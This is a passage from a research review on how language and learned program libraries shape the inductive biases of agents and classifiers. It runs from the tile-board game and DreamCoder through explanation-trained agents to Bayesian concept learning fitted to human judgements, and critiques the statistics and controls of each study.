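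However, the published comparison illustrates the idea but hardly tests it, because it used only three boards, all relatively simple and containing lines. Three boards give only three pairs, and two unrelated embeddings would rank three pairs in the same order one time in six. Kumar and colleagues already had the embeddings needed to compare all 124,750 pairs in the full set of 500 boards.

### Agents trained with and without a library

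The agents that predicted features from programs with a library did much better on GSP boards than on control boards ($p < 0.0001$), as people do. Those that predicted features from programs without a library also scored slightly better on GSP boards, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.11$). Kumar and colleagues conclude that the library makes the agents more human-like. They also note that training on these programs lowered performance on the control boards.

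The agents trained with a library show a human-like pattern, but it is less certain that the library is responsible. As with the autoencoder agent, supporting that claim requires a direct comparison of performance gaps, which the two p-values do not provide.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the performance gaps of the two kinds of agent have the same standard error, $s$. A p-value of 0.11 then corresponds to a gap of about $1.6s$, and a p-value just under 0.0001 to one of about $3.9s$. The gaps differ by $2.3s$, but the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 1.4s$. So

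$$\frac{2.3s}{1.4s} \approx 1.6,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.1. In this case, one gap would be highly significant and the other not, yet there would be no significant difference between them.

The true figures may well be more favourable, since the first p-value could be far below 0.0001. A gap of at least $4.4s$ for the agents with a library would make the difference significant at the usual 0.05 level, but we can't tell from the published p-values whether the gap is that large.

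Kumar and colleagues also plot the performance gap of every kind of agent in one figure. The gap is the right quantity to compare, but they report no test of the difference between any two gaps, so readers cannot tell from the figure whether the gaps differ reliably. With 15 trained agents of each kind, they could simply calculate a gap for each agent and compare the two groups of 15. They made the same kind of direct comparison for the correlations with description length.

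The description experiment is stronger on this point, because the agents with human and synthetic descriptions had clear preferences in opposite directions.

Even the agents without a library leaned slightly towards the GSP boards, unlike those with synthetic descriptions. If the tendency is real, it could come from the base language, in which some of the patterns people like already have short programs. A full row takes four commands, while coloring only the four corners takes 18 if the pointer goes around the edge, because the program has to lift and lower the pen and move the pointer between corners. A synthetic description lists four positions in either case.

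### A network that only guessed tiles

The agents that predicted the features of an ordinary tile-guessing network improved on both kinds of board, without favouring the GSP boards. That control doesn't show what made the recognition network different, because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the two networks differ in design, training goal and training data, which for DreamCoder includes random "dreams". Comparing the recognition networks trained with and without library learning is more informative, because both have the same basic design and learn to predict commands.

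The tile-guessing network may also have been especially helpful on the control boards, which came from a network trained for much the same job. If two such networks learn similar statistics, an agent that learns the features of one should do better on the other's boards. A better comparison might be a network trained to sort GSP boards by a property unrelated to programs or missing tiles.

### Someone has to choose the base language

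The drawing language suits these boards well because its commands make it easy to draw lines and corners, which are common in the patterns people produced. With different commands, such as one that colors the tile at a given row and column, the same search might have found different subroutines and given the agents a different bias. Kumar and colleagues say that having to design a base language for each kind of task is an important limitation.

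Designing such a language is difficult even if the only aim is to solve problems. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, point out that leaving out an important command can make a task impossible, while adding unnecessary ones can make the search too slow. To make agents human-like, the language should also express simply what people find simple. A researcher who already knows how to design it that way has done part of the work the method was supposed to do.

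Researchers can reduce their own influence by starting with very few commands and letting library learning supply the rest. Ellis and colleagues tried this by giving DreamCoder a small subset of the commands in Lisp, a programming language from 1959. DreamCoder solved all 20 introductory programming exercises and reinvented many standard routines for handling lists, but it needed about five days on 64 processors. The choice of tasks still influences the result, because the library reflects whatever the tasks have in common.

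Another approach is to search for the language itself. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) explains that library learning first finds particular solutions and then looks for parts they share. The paper's own method instead looks for a library in which every task has some solution, so it doesn't depend on which solutions a search happened to find first. Kumar and colleagues suggest a third possibility, a general-purpose graphics language that could describe many visual environments, so that researchers would not have to start again for each one.

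### Letting words guide the library

Programs and descriptions need not be separate training targets. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*, had already combined them in a method called LAPS, which extends DreamCoder. It treats a program $\rho$ and a description $d$ as two results of one process:

$$P(\rho, d) = P(\rho \mid L)\,P(d \mid \rho, L).$$

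The second factor is a simple translation model that learns which words tend to go with which commands and subroutines. LAPS favors a library whose parts match individual words well.

Wong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a program that draws a large hexagon. Compression alone may extract a subroutine from such programs that draws only polygons with sides of length 3, because that is enough to shorten the solutions so far. People use "gon" for polygons of every size, which suggests a more general subroutine that takes the side length as an input. Compression alone may not extract this version, because it saves less length on the training tasks, even though it would be more useful later.

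On 111 new drawing tasks, DreamCoder solved 43% on average, and full LAPS solved 82%. Most of the improvement came from using language to guide the search, including an assumption that unfamiliar words probably refer to subroutines that are not yet in common use. Adding the preference for a library that matches words raised the average only from 80% to 82%.

The resulting library was still better when no descriptions were available. A search guided only by the library's probabilities solved 62% of the drawing tasks with the best LAPS library and 41% with the best DreamCoder library. Language had improved the concepts the system kept, partly by helping it solve more tasks to learn from.

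LAPS also provides evidence on whether descriptions have to come from people. In one comparison, the training descriptions were either human or generated from templates, and the test descriptions were human in both cases. The system trained on template descriptions solved 89% of the drawing tasks, and the one trained on human descriptions solved 59%. One might expect the reverse from the tile game, where human descriptions had the more human-like effect.

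The LAPS templates, however, name shapes and relations, as in "a small nine gon next to a small square", whereas the synthetic descriptions of the tile boards list coordinates. LAPS therefore supports the idea that templates can work well if they contain the right concepts. But it measures how many tasks a system solves, not whether the system's choices resemble people's, so it can't show that such templates would give an agent a human-like bias.

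LILO, which Grand and colleagues built two years later, replaces the word-by-word translation model with a large language model that proposes programs based on descriptions of the tasks. A faster compression algorithm called Stitch then finds subroutines, and a language model names and briefly explains each one. On a version of the same drawing problem, LILO solved 49% of the new tasks on average, compared with 29% for DreamCoder guided by language. The results varied widely over only three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for LILO.

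Stitch labels its subroutines with numbers, such as "fn_42". The language model's success rate on text-editing tasks was 76% without a library, but fell to 53% when it was given these numbered subroutines. Meaningful names raised the rate to 63%, still below the rate without a library. LILO reached 77% only when it also had a conventional program search, and the language model did equally well with that search and no library. The library therefore added little to the success rate on text editing, although it made later searches without language more successful.

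More recent systems build libraries of mathematical results instead of drawing routines. *VeriBase* (2026) describes two, LEGO-Prover and DreamProver, which collect proven lemmas for use in later proofs. But *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined LEGO-Prover and another system, TroVE, and found that neither directly reused what it had learned, and that indirect reuse could not fully explain their better results. The tile-board programs do call their learned subroutines, since they could not otherwise have been shorter on average with library learning.

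## Image classifiers trained on captions and agents trained on explanations

Researchers had used descriptions only during training before the tile game. The first experiments helped image classifiers recognise new categories from a few pictures, and later ones extended the idea to agents in more complex worlds. They show that descriptions can improve learning and even determine which feature a system uses to generalise. But they mainly measure accuracy or reward, and none compares the system's choices with people's on the same items.

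### Learning a category from a few pictures

A few-shot classifier recognises new categories from very few examples. In an $N$-way, $K$-shot task, it receives $K$ labelled pictures of each of $N$ categories and must assign further pictures, called queries, to the right category. It is trained on many such tasks and then tested on categories that were not among them. Random guessing in a five-way task gives 20% accuracy.

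With one photograph per category, the classifier is in much the same position as a player who has uncovered three red tiles. A picture of a yellow bird on a branch fits "yellow birds", "birds with short beaks" and "pictures with leaves in the background" equally well, and the classifier's inductive bias determines which category it learns.

Prototype networks, a common design, put this bias into an encoder $f$ that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The average over the $K$ examples of category $n$ is its prototype $c_n$, and the network gives a query $x$ the probabilities

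$$P(n \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(c_n, f(x))}}{\sum_m e^{s(c_m, f(x))}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity. If a query has a similarity of 3 to one prototype and 1 to each of the other four, the first category gets $e^3/(e^3 + 4e) \approx 65\%$. An encoder that mostly records backgrounds will find two different birds similar because both have leaves behind them. Descriptions can help by changing what the encoder records.

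### Guessing a description of the new category

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, made the classifier's decision depend on a description. Their system, L3, has two trained parts. An interpreter takes a picture and a description and outputs the probability that they match. A proposer takes a few example pictures and writes descriptions of what they have in common. The training tasks come with descriptions, but the test tasks do not. At test, the proposer therefore writes ten candidates, and L3 keeps the one that best fits the examples $x_j$:

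$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w} \sum_j \log f(x_j; w).$$

Here $f(x; w)$ is the interpreter's output. L3 then uses $\hat w$ to judge the new picture.

The image test came from ShapeWorld, a program that draws simple colored shapes. Each task shows four pictures that fit a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and the model must decide whether a fifth picture fits it. The descriptions came from a grammar with a 30-word vocabulary. After 9,000 training tasks, L3 answered 70% of the test items correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing and 64% for a similar network without language. When the researchers gave L3 the true description instead of having it infer one, it reached 78%, so poorly inferred descriptions account for only about a quarter of its errors.

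Because all four examples are positive, fit alone can't rule out a description that is too broad. Every picture with a blue shape near a yellow triangle also has a blue shape near a triangle, so a perfect interpreter would score both descriptions equally. If L3 keeps the broader one, it will accept a picture with a blue shape near a green triangle. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which fits a model to human judgements, weighs several descriptions by their probability instead of committing to one.

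Andreas and colleagues also tested L3 on string editing. The system sees five words before and after a hidden change and has to apply the same change to a sixth. This time people wrote the descriptions. L3 got 76% of the test items exactly right, compared with 62% for a network without language. On the validation set, it did better with descriptions it had inferred itself (80%) than with the ones people had written (75%), partly because some people had written that they had no idea. L3 also selects the descriptions that best fit the examples, which need not be the ones a person would give.

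In a third test, which used reinforcement learning, an agent looks for treasure that is always buried at the same offset from some landmark, but it is not told the landmark or the offset. L3 draws 100 descriptions of possible locations, tries each for ten episodes, keeps the most successful and then improves the agent's behaviour by ordinary training. Its reward rose quickly once it had chosen a description. Almost any description of a location gives the agent at least a coherent plan, whereas exploring by random moves rarely tests a sensible idea about where the treasure is.

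Annotators of the string puzzles had to produce the sixth word correctly, with the help of hints, before they could describe the rule. But Andreas and colleagues don't compare people's answers or mistakes with L3's, and they report no human results for the shapes or the treasure hunt. Their experiments show better generalisation but don't establish that L3 answers as people do.

### Dropping the language after training

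L3 uses language twice, as a training signal for its image features and as a step in each decision. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, asked which of the two was responsible for its success. Their own method, language-shaped learning (LSL), keeps only the training signal. A prototype network learns to classify pictures, and a small language model learns to produce the category's descriptions from its prototype. The combined loss is

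$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda \sum_n \sum_j \log g(w_{nj} \mid \tilde c_n),$$

where $w_{nj}$ is the $j$th description of category $n$, $\tilde c_n$ is the average over all its pictures in the task, and $g$ is the probability that the language model gives to the description. At test, the researchers discard the language model and classify with the encoder alone. This is the arrangement that Kumar and colleagues later used for the tile game, except that LSL predicts the words themselves rather than an embedding.

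For a more realistic test than ShapeWorld, Mu and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species, 100 for training and 50 for the final test. Crowdworkers had described individual photographs. The researchers kept 20 descriptions per species and removed the links to particular photographs, so a description might mention something visible in only one photograph of that species. In each task, the model classified photographs into five species after seeing one example of each.

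| Method | ShapeWorld | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| L3 | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| LSL | 67.3% | 61.2% |

LSL and L3 perform about equally well on ShapeWorld, given 95% margins of about one percentage point either way. Both L3 and the network without language scored 3 to 4 points lower than Andreas and colleagues had reported, probably because of differences in the software and the regenerated test set. On the birds, LSL gained 3.3 points and L3 fell below the network without language. L3 had to write descriptions of unfamiliar birds after training on only 2,000 captions, and it sometimes got the colors wrong. Mu and colleagues conclude that L3's benefit probably comes from training the encoder to predict language, and that relying on a written description at test time can reduce accuracy.

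Andreas and colleagues had already tried an auxiliary loss for predicting descriptions and found no benefit on the test sets. Mu and colleagues explain that the earlier network had separate encoders for the examples and the query, and only the example encoder had to predict language. The query encoder therefore got no training signal from the descriptions and overfitted.

### What the captions contribute

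Mu and colleagues then damaged the captions in several ways. Captions with only the color words, or without them, helped less than the full text. Shuffling the words within each caption reduced accuracy on the birds but made surprisingly little difference on ShapeWorld, where the network can often infer the relation from the pictures once it has learned which shapes matter.

They also assigned whole captions to the wrong tasks. The wrong captions hurt performance on ShapeWorld, while on the bird images the classifier did no worse than one trained without language. The full benefit therefore depends on captions that match the pictures. The tile-game experiments still lack this control.

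Descriptions can improve generalisation without a pretrained language model, at least when the vocabulary is tiny and the template already names shapes and colors. On ShapeWorld, LSL started with random word embeddings, learned its 30-word language from the captions alone, and still gained almost seven points. Starting with pretrained embeddings made no significant difference.

More recent evidence on how much caption quality matters is mixed. *BioCAP* (2025) trained a model to recognise organisms using machine-written captions. It found that better captions considerably improved image retrieval and zero-shot classification but hardly changed few-shot accuracy, averaged over ten tasks.

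Language has also become easy to supply at test time. *PMCE* (2026) runs a pretrained captioning model on every image, including the unlabelled queries, and combines the caption with the image features. This may be convenient for a classifier, but an experiment on whether language has changed a network's prior has to keep language out of the test.

Mu and colleagues did not test people on either set of tasks, so their results don't show whether LSL makes the same kinds of errors as people. An accuracy of 61.2% could come from many patterns of errors, and people might classify some birds more accurately than LSL does but confuse others that LSL distinguishes.

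### An odd-one-out game with explanations

Image classifiers receive the right answer for every training picture, while an agent often learns only that it failed, with little indication of why. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) therefore trained agents to predict explanations as they acted.

In their basic task, the agent is in a room with four objects and earns a reward for choosing the one that is unique in some way. An invented example shows why this is hard:

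| Object | Color | Shape | Texture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | green | triangle | striped | corner |
| B | purple | triangle | solid | corner |
| C | purple | square | striped | center |
| D | purple | square | solid | center |

Object A is the odd one out because of its color. But among the first three objects, B has a unique texture and C has a unique shape and position, so the agent can't be sure until it has looked at D.

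A program supplied two kinds of explanation during training. When the agent stood next to an object, a property explanation listed the object's features, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After the agent chose an object, a reward explanation named the feature that made the choice right or, if the choice was wrong, the features the object shared with others.

The agent learned to produce explanations word by word, starting with no knowledge of language. It never received them as input, and none were provided at test time. Unlike in the tile game, its prediction head came after its memory, so mistakes in the explanations also changed how it remembered objects.

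Lampinen and colleagues built a two-dimensional version of the task seen from above and a three-dimensional version seen from the agent's viewpoint, in which size replaced shape. The agent trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in two dimensions and 92.7% in three. The agent trained without them chose correctly 61.9% and 29.5% of the time. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

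The agent that scored 61.9% mastered position, partly learned color, and learned little about shape and texture. Its score was close to the 62.5% that an agent would get by always solving the position and color tasks and guessing in the rest, if the four features came up equally often. When the researchers left only position and color as possible answers, the agent learned as fast without explanations as with them. The explanations mattered for the features that the network did not readily learn from reward.

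Several controls narrow down what the explanations did:

- Agents in the flat version also learned to reconstruct the image, which contains far more information than a sentence. Reconstruction without explanations was not enough, and explanations worked without reconstruction.
- Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones were useless. Ones that fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing helped, but learning was much slower.
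- Explanations given as inputs brought no benefit. This agrees with the earlier finding that predicting a depth map helped an agent more than receiving it.

Unlike the reward itself, a reward explanation identifies which feature mattered. The comparison with reconstruction shows that the amount of information is not what counts, but the agent may have needed only that one fact. Lampinen and colleagues say that non-linguistic targets that highlight the same features could probably have the same effect.

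### Choosing which feature the agent generalises by

The experiment most relevant to priors trains agents on tasks with several correct solutions. One object is unique in color, shape and texture, so an agent can earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object has a unique color, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth has no unique feature.

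Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents without explanations and others with explanations that mentioned only one feature. The table shows how often the agents chose the object that was unique in each feature.

| Feature | Trained without explanations | Trained with explanations of this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The training rewards were the same for every agent and fitted all three generalisations equally well. The explanations changed which generalisation the agent learned, which is a change of inductive bias in the strict sense. Each condition had only three trained agents, but the differences between conditions are far larger than the variation among agents within a condition.

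This supports the mechanism that Kumar and colleagues proposed for the tile game, where people's descriptions made an agent better at the boards people find easy. It also shows that the mechanism works regardless of whose preferences the text contains. The researchers chose the feature and used a template to turn it into sentences, and the agent followed texture almost as reliably as shape. No people took the test, so the result shows that language can steer generalisation but doesn't show that it steers agents towards human choices.

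With a small change, the experiment with ambiguous tasks could test how human-like the agents are. Researchers could ask people to explain why the object in each task is the odd one out, without deciding beforehand which feature they should mention, and train agents on those explanations. Other people would then take the same test as the agents.

### Learning to experiment

In a harder version, the relevant feature changes from one episode to the next, and the agent has to find out which one counts. Each episode has four rounds. In each of the first three, the agent can use a magic wand once to change an object's color, shape or texture, and it earns 1 point if it then picks an object that is unique in the relevant feature. In the last round, the wand doesn't work, a different object is unique in each feature, and the correct choice earns 10 points.

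Sometimes all the objects start out alike, and the agent only has to change one and pick it. In harder episodes, the features come in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, changing a red one to blue leaves three blue objects, so the agent has to pick the remaining red one.

Agents trained with explanations chose correctly in 96.9% of the easy cases and 90.5% of the hard ones. Without explanations, they stayed at about 24% in both. In this experiment, the reward explanations also named the feature that mattered in each episode. At test, the agents no longer had this help and had to infer the feature from their own experiments.

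An explanation of this kind helps the agent much as a teacher's comment might help a student, but the agent learns from it very differently. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people can learn from a single explanation because they already know the language, while their agents needed many repetitions of similar sentences. The researchers did not test people on any of the tasks.

### Captions for larger image classifiers

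Researchers still use the idea behind language-shaped learning, with pretrained models doing most of the writing. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, May 2026) applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A captioning model described each training picture, a second model reduced the caption to keywords, and a frozen language model turned the keywords into an embedding. The classifier learned to pick out each picture's own embedding from all those in the same batch. The researchers then removed the text head, leaving an ordinary image classifier.

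Training with captions improved accuracy for all 15 classifiers tested, mostly by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points and at most by 2.7. The average gain on other image collections was about one point. Captions helped most when they added information missing from the label.

Nauen and colleagues rescaled their embeddings so that every direction varied equally, because embeddings often vary mainly along a few directions, which can obscure smaller but meaningful differences. In the tile game, if the language model had given all of Kumar and colleagues' coordinate lists nearly the same embedding, this step would magnify whatever differences remained. Training an agent on the rescaled embeddings would show whether the synthetic descriptions failed because of their content or because of how the encoder represented them.

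### Two ways of adding language, tested in October 2026

Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested a wider range of abilities, using one description for each class instead of a caption for each picture. Their explicit method compares pictures in pairs. Let $S_v$ contain the similarities between the image features of all $N$ pictures in a batch, and $S_l$ the similarities between the descriptions of their classes. The loss is

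$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2}\,\lVert S_v - S_l \rVert^2 .$$

If the descriptions of cats and dogs have similar embeddings, pictures of cats and dogs should get similar features. This method needs the language model only during training. The implicit method uses no descriptions and instead places a frozen piece of a language model between the image encoder and the final classifier, where it stays at test time.

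| Test | Baseline | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet50 network | 71.5% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
| Faces with a misleading cue | 61.3% | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Of these, women who are not blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |

The face test resembles the ambiguous odd-one-out tasks. The classifier has to tell men from women, but most of the women in the training data are blonde and most of the men are not, so it can rely on hair color instead. Both methods reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it. Even the better one classified women who are not blonde only slightly more accurately than chance. In a similar test, accuracy on waterbirds photographed against land rose from 12.5% to 20.2% at best, so the classifiers still mostly followed the background.

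It is unclear how much of the improvement on faces comes from language. In the explicit method, the descriptions affect training only through their similarities. With two classes, the target similarity is 1 for two pictures of the same class and some fixed number for two pictures of different classes, so the descriptions contribute only that number. The loss may help simply because it pulls together all pictures of women, whatever their hair color. A control could set the number by hand, without a language model.

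The paper's controls support this. With deliberately mismatched descriptions, accuracy on faces was still 68.9%, which preserves about 70% of the full gain over the baseline. Swapping the two descriptions would leave every target similarity unchanged, so the shortfall must come from another kind of mismatch or from variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, where ten descriptions can express a richer set of relations, mismatched ones lowered accuracy to 93.1%, below the baseline. The content does seem to matter there, although correct descriptions added only 0.3 points.

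The implicit method raises a similar doubt. Gowda and colleagues scrambled the frozen weights, which should destroy most of what the language model had learned, but accuracy on faces was still 70.9%, preserving about two thirds of the gain. Attention combines information across tokens, but they feed the language model each picture as a single token, so the block can only apply a fixed transformation to the visual features. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the attention mechanism filters those features.

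Gowda and colleagues come closest to claiming human-likeness when they test classifiers on images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a car and the texture of a keyboard. Standard classifiers mostly went by texture, and both kinds of language guidance moved them towards shape. The researchers call this more human-like because earlier studies found that people rely more on shape. This is evidence about the direction of the change, but they didn't show these images to people, so it remains unknown how close the classifiers came to human behaviour, or whether any of them overshot it, as the agent with brief descriptions did in the tile game.

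### Agents that describe their own situation

For agents, the most recent test comes from September 2026. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to predict a short report on their own situation, which they call a rationale. It has five lines:

- the agent's position and heading
- the goal
- the current subgoal
- the last action, and whether it brought the agent closer to success
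- what the agent is carrying

A program writes each report by filling in a template from the state of the simulated world, so no person has to. The agent is trained to predict the report and never receives it as input.

The agents played in a nine-by-nine grid world but saw only a five-by-five area in front of them. In many tasks, they had to create the goal object by bringing other objects together according to hidden rules. They did not know the goal either, and earned a reward only if they reached it before the episode ended. Nasir and colleagues chose 60 tasks, 15 at each of four difficulty levels, and trained ten agents per task with the new method, STRAT, and ten with PPO alone.

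| Level | What the task requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Reach or hold an object that is already there | Both methods succeed |
| Medium | Create an object, then reach or hold it | STRAT better on every task |
| Hard | Create an object and put it beside another | STRAT better on about 40%; neither solves the rest |
| Hardest | Line up objects at an intermediate step | Both fail |

In two medium tasks that the researchers examined closely, predicting only the goal and subgoal gave poor results, even though those lines might seem the most valuable because they state facts the agent can't observe. Predicting only the position and the last action worked about as well as predicting the full report, and somewhat better in one task. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it has to keep track of its movements to predict its position, and that ability also helps it find its way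 back to an object.

It is doubtful whether the benefit has much to do with language. Of the 90 words and numbers in the report, 66 never change, and the other 24 amount to a list of variables. An agent that predicted the same variables as plain categories would receive the same information. Nasir and colleagues did not include such an agent, so their comparison shows that predicting the state helps, but not whether putting it into words adds anything.

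The choice of what to report came from a psychological theory that divides people's knowledge of places into landmarks, routes and an overall map. However, Nasir and colleagues did not test people on the tasks, and an agent that finds objects more often does not necessarily search for them as a person would.

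## Concept-learning models with language-based priors, compared with human judgements

For decades psychologists have asked people to work out a hidden concept from a few examples, and many have kept every answer. Researchers can give a model the same examples and compare its answers with people's, which the work on captions and explanations did not do. Kevin Ellis, who also led the work on DreamCoder, made this comparison in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), using a model whose hypotheses are English sentences.

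### Weighing sentences about numbers

In the number game, a player sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, and judges whether other numbers belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the other powers of two belong. They think 24 is possible and 23 extremely unlikely.

Ellis gives the examples to Codex, a language model trained on program code, and has it complete the phrase "The number is" up to 100 times or so. Codex then translates each proposed concept into a short Python program. Running the program on the numbers from 1 to 100 gives the concept's members. Each concept $C$ gets a weight proportional to its prior times its likelihood:

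$$w_C \propto p(C) \prod_k p(X_k \mid C).$$

The likelihood treats the examples $X_k$ as random draws from the concept $C$. Each of the concept's $|C|$ members has probability $1/|C|$, so every example that fits both a narrow concept and a broad one has a higher likelihood under the narrow one.

The following table works through three concepts. The relative priors are invented.

| Concept | Members | Relative prior | Weight after 16 | Weight after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
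|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 200 | 21.7% | 0.08% |
| Powers of two | 7 | 100 | 77.4% | 98.1% |
| Powers of two except 32 | 6 | 1 | 0.9% | 1.8% |

For the last column, the products of prior and likelihood are

$$\frac{200}{50^4} \approx 0.00003, \qquad \frac{100}{7^4} \approx 0.0416, \qquad \frac{1}{6^4} \approx 0.0008,$$

and dividing each by their sum gives the weights. "Powers of two except 32" actually has the highest likelihood, nearly twice that of "powers of two". It stays improbable only because its prior is so low.

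To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the weights of the concepts that contain it. In this example, 32 gets 98.2%, 24 gets 0.08% and 23 gets 0%.

People are less sure than that about 24. Ellis therefore raises every product to the power $1/T$ before the division, where $T$ is a temperature. With $T = 4$, the three weights become 11%, 65% and 24%, so 24 has an 11% chance of belonging. But the temperature also flattens the prior, and the strange concept that leaves out 32 gains even more weight than the even numbers do.

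The model also allows a small chance $\epsilon$ that an example is a random number. If $\epsilon$ is 5%, a number that isn't a power of two has a likelihood of 0.0005 under the concept "powers of two", compared with 0.136 for a number that is. One exception therefore counts heavily against the concept but doesn't rule it out.

Codex may propose the same sentence many times. The standard correction divides each sentence's weight by the probability of proposing it. Ellis removed duplicates instead, because GPT-4, which he needed for a later experiment, does not provide these probabilities. On the number concepts, where he could try both methods, removing duplicates matched people's judgements slightly better.

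### Tuning the prior to people's answers

Ellis tried two versions of the prior. The untuned version is the probability that CodeGen, a small open language model, gives to the sentence. It depends on wording as well as meaning, so two phrasings of the same concept can get quite different priors.

The tuned prior starts from a pretrained sentence encoder, which turns each sentence into an embedding $\phi(C)$ of 384 numbers. A list of 384 adjustable weights, $\theta$, then determines the prior:

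$$p_\theta(C) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \phi(C)}.$$

Ellis fits $\theta$ to human judgements. For each test item, let $r$ be the share of people who said that it belongs to the concept (or their average rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and $p$ the model's probability. Training maximises the sum of

$$r \log p + (1 - r)\log(1 - p)$$

over all the items. Each term is largest when $p = r$. If the temperature is 1, the slope of this term works out as

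$$\nabla_\theta = (r - p)\,(\bar\phi_{\text{in}} - \bar\phi_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{in}}$ is the weighted average embedding of the proposed concepts that contain the item, and $\bar\phi_{\text{out}}$ that of the concepts that don't.

Suppose people accept 24 more often than the model does. Then $r - p$ is positive, and training makes "even numbers" more probable relative to "powers of two". It also raises the prior of sentences with similar embeddings, such as "divisible by 2", even if nobody proposed them for these examples. Participants only have to judge numbers, not describe concepts.

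### Eight people's ratings of numbers

The human ratings came from Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 dissertation. Eight participants saw eight sets of example numbers and rated other numbers on a scale from 1 to 7. Ellis used a simple adjustment to map the model's probabilities onto this scale, then compared them with the participants' average rating for each number.

With 50 to 100 proposals, the untuned prior already fitted people's ratings reasonably well, and the tuned prior fitted them very closely. Several alternatives did worse:

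- When Codex proposed concepts as Python code instead of English, the fit was much poorer, even with a tuned prior.
- When Codex proposed concepts without seeing the examples, too few of them were relevant.
- DreamCoder, which considered about 10,000 programs per set of examples, also fitted people less well, although it had found good programs for all eight sets.
- GPT-4, asked directly whether a number belonged, gave answers very different from people's.

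The result for the untuned prior is more surprising, since only a few settings, such as the temperature, were fitted to the ratings. Tuning added hundreds of adjustable weights, fitted to at most 800 average ratings. Ellis held out data by dividing the ratings into ten parts and predicting each from the other nine. But with only eight sets of examples, the held-out ratings must mostly have come from sets that were also in the training data. A model that has already learned how people rate 4 after seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64 can much more easily predict how they rate 32 after the same examples.

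DreamCoder and the tuned model differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one difference. Ellis attributes the gap partly to the use of English and partly to how the two systems learn a prior. DreamCoder learned its prior by solving the tasks, while the tuned model learned its prior by fitting people's ratings.

### Learning an alien word

A much larger data set comes from a 2016 experiment by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues, in which people learned the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". On each round, participants saw one to five shapes that varied in size, color and form, and marked the ones they thought were wudsy. They then saw the right answers before the next round. The word might mean "green triangle", or something that depends on the whole group, such as "the largest one". The experiment had 1,596 participants and 112 concepts, with about 20 people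 per concept.

Ellis used the first 15 of the 25 rounds. GPT-4 proposed about 100 new rules per round, and the model weighed every rule proposed so far. Because people forget, earlier examples count for less. The log-likelihood of each example is multiplied by

$$(1 + K - k)^{-\beta},$$

where $k$ is the example's position and $K$ the number of examples so far. With $\beta = 0.5$, the latest example counts fully and the one three places before it counts half.

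The tuned model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses and came within 3% of their accuracy. It was more accurate than GPT-4 alone and fit people's responses much better. But GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in one word, so the comparison is little evidence of how it would perform if it could reason before answering, or of how later models would perform.

The model also made some of the same mistakes as people. For one concept, an object was wudsy if it was blue and the largest in its group. People seem to have learned "the largest blue one" instead, and so did the model. This error is better evidence of a shared bias than accuracy is, because feedback about the right answers would not teach it.

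In this experiment the untuned prior was not good enough. Ellis suggests that these rules can take many more grammatical forms than the number concepts, so a prior that is sensitive to wording is wrong more often. He also tuned a version to give correct answers instead of human ones. It was slightly more accurate than people but predicted their responses less well.

The strongest competing model used no English. It searched through formulas built from 28 logical and visual primitives that the data set's creator had chosen for these concepts, and Ellis tuned its prior to the human data too. It fit the human judgements only somewhat less well than Ellis's own model, so English was not essential for a good fit here. The main advantage of English was a smaller search. The competing model made roughly a billion proposals in total, while Ellis's model made about 100 per round.

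### Held-out people and held-out concepts

Each of the 112 concepts had been run twice, with different participants and different random examples. Ellis tuned the prior on one run and tested it on the other. This rules out the model merely memorising one group's answers, but both runs used the same concepts, so a table of how quickly the first group learned each concept would also predict the second group's results fairly well.

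The tuned prior has enough weights to store something like a table with a separate prior probability for each sentence. If the embeddings of 112 sentences are linearly independent, 384 weights can give each sentence whatever prior probability fits best, without capturing any general preference. Training may not have gone that far, but the held-out run would not show it if it had.

A stricter test would be to tune the prior on, say, 90 of the concepts and predict people's responses to the other 22. The proposed rules don't depend on the prior, so Ellis could reuse all of GPT-4's output and repeat only the tuning, which took at most an hour on a laptop.

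He tested two concepts that were not in the data set, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", on 16 new participants. Using the prior it had learned from the old concepts, the model predicted that people would learn the majority color after two rounds and the least common color after four. People needed two and three rounds, respectively. The competing formula-based model could not learn either concept because its primitives cannot express them.

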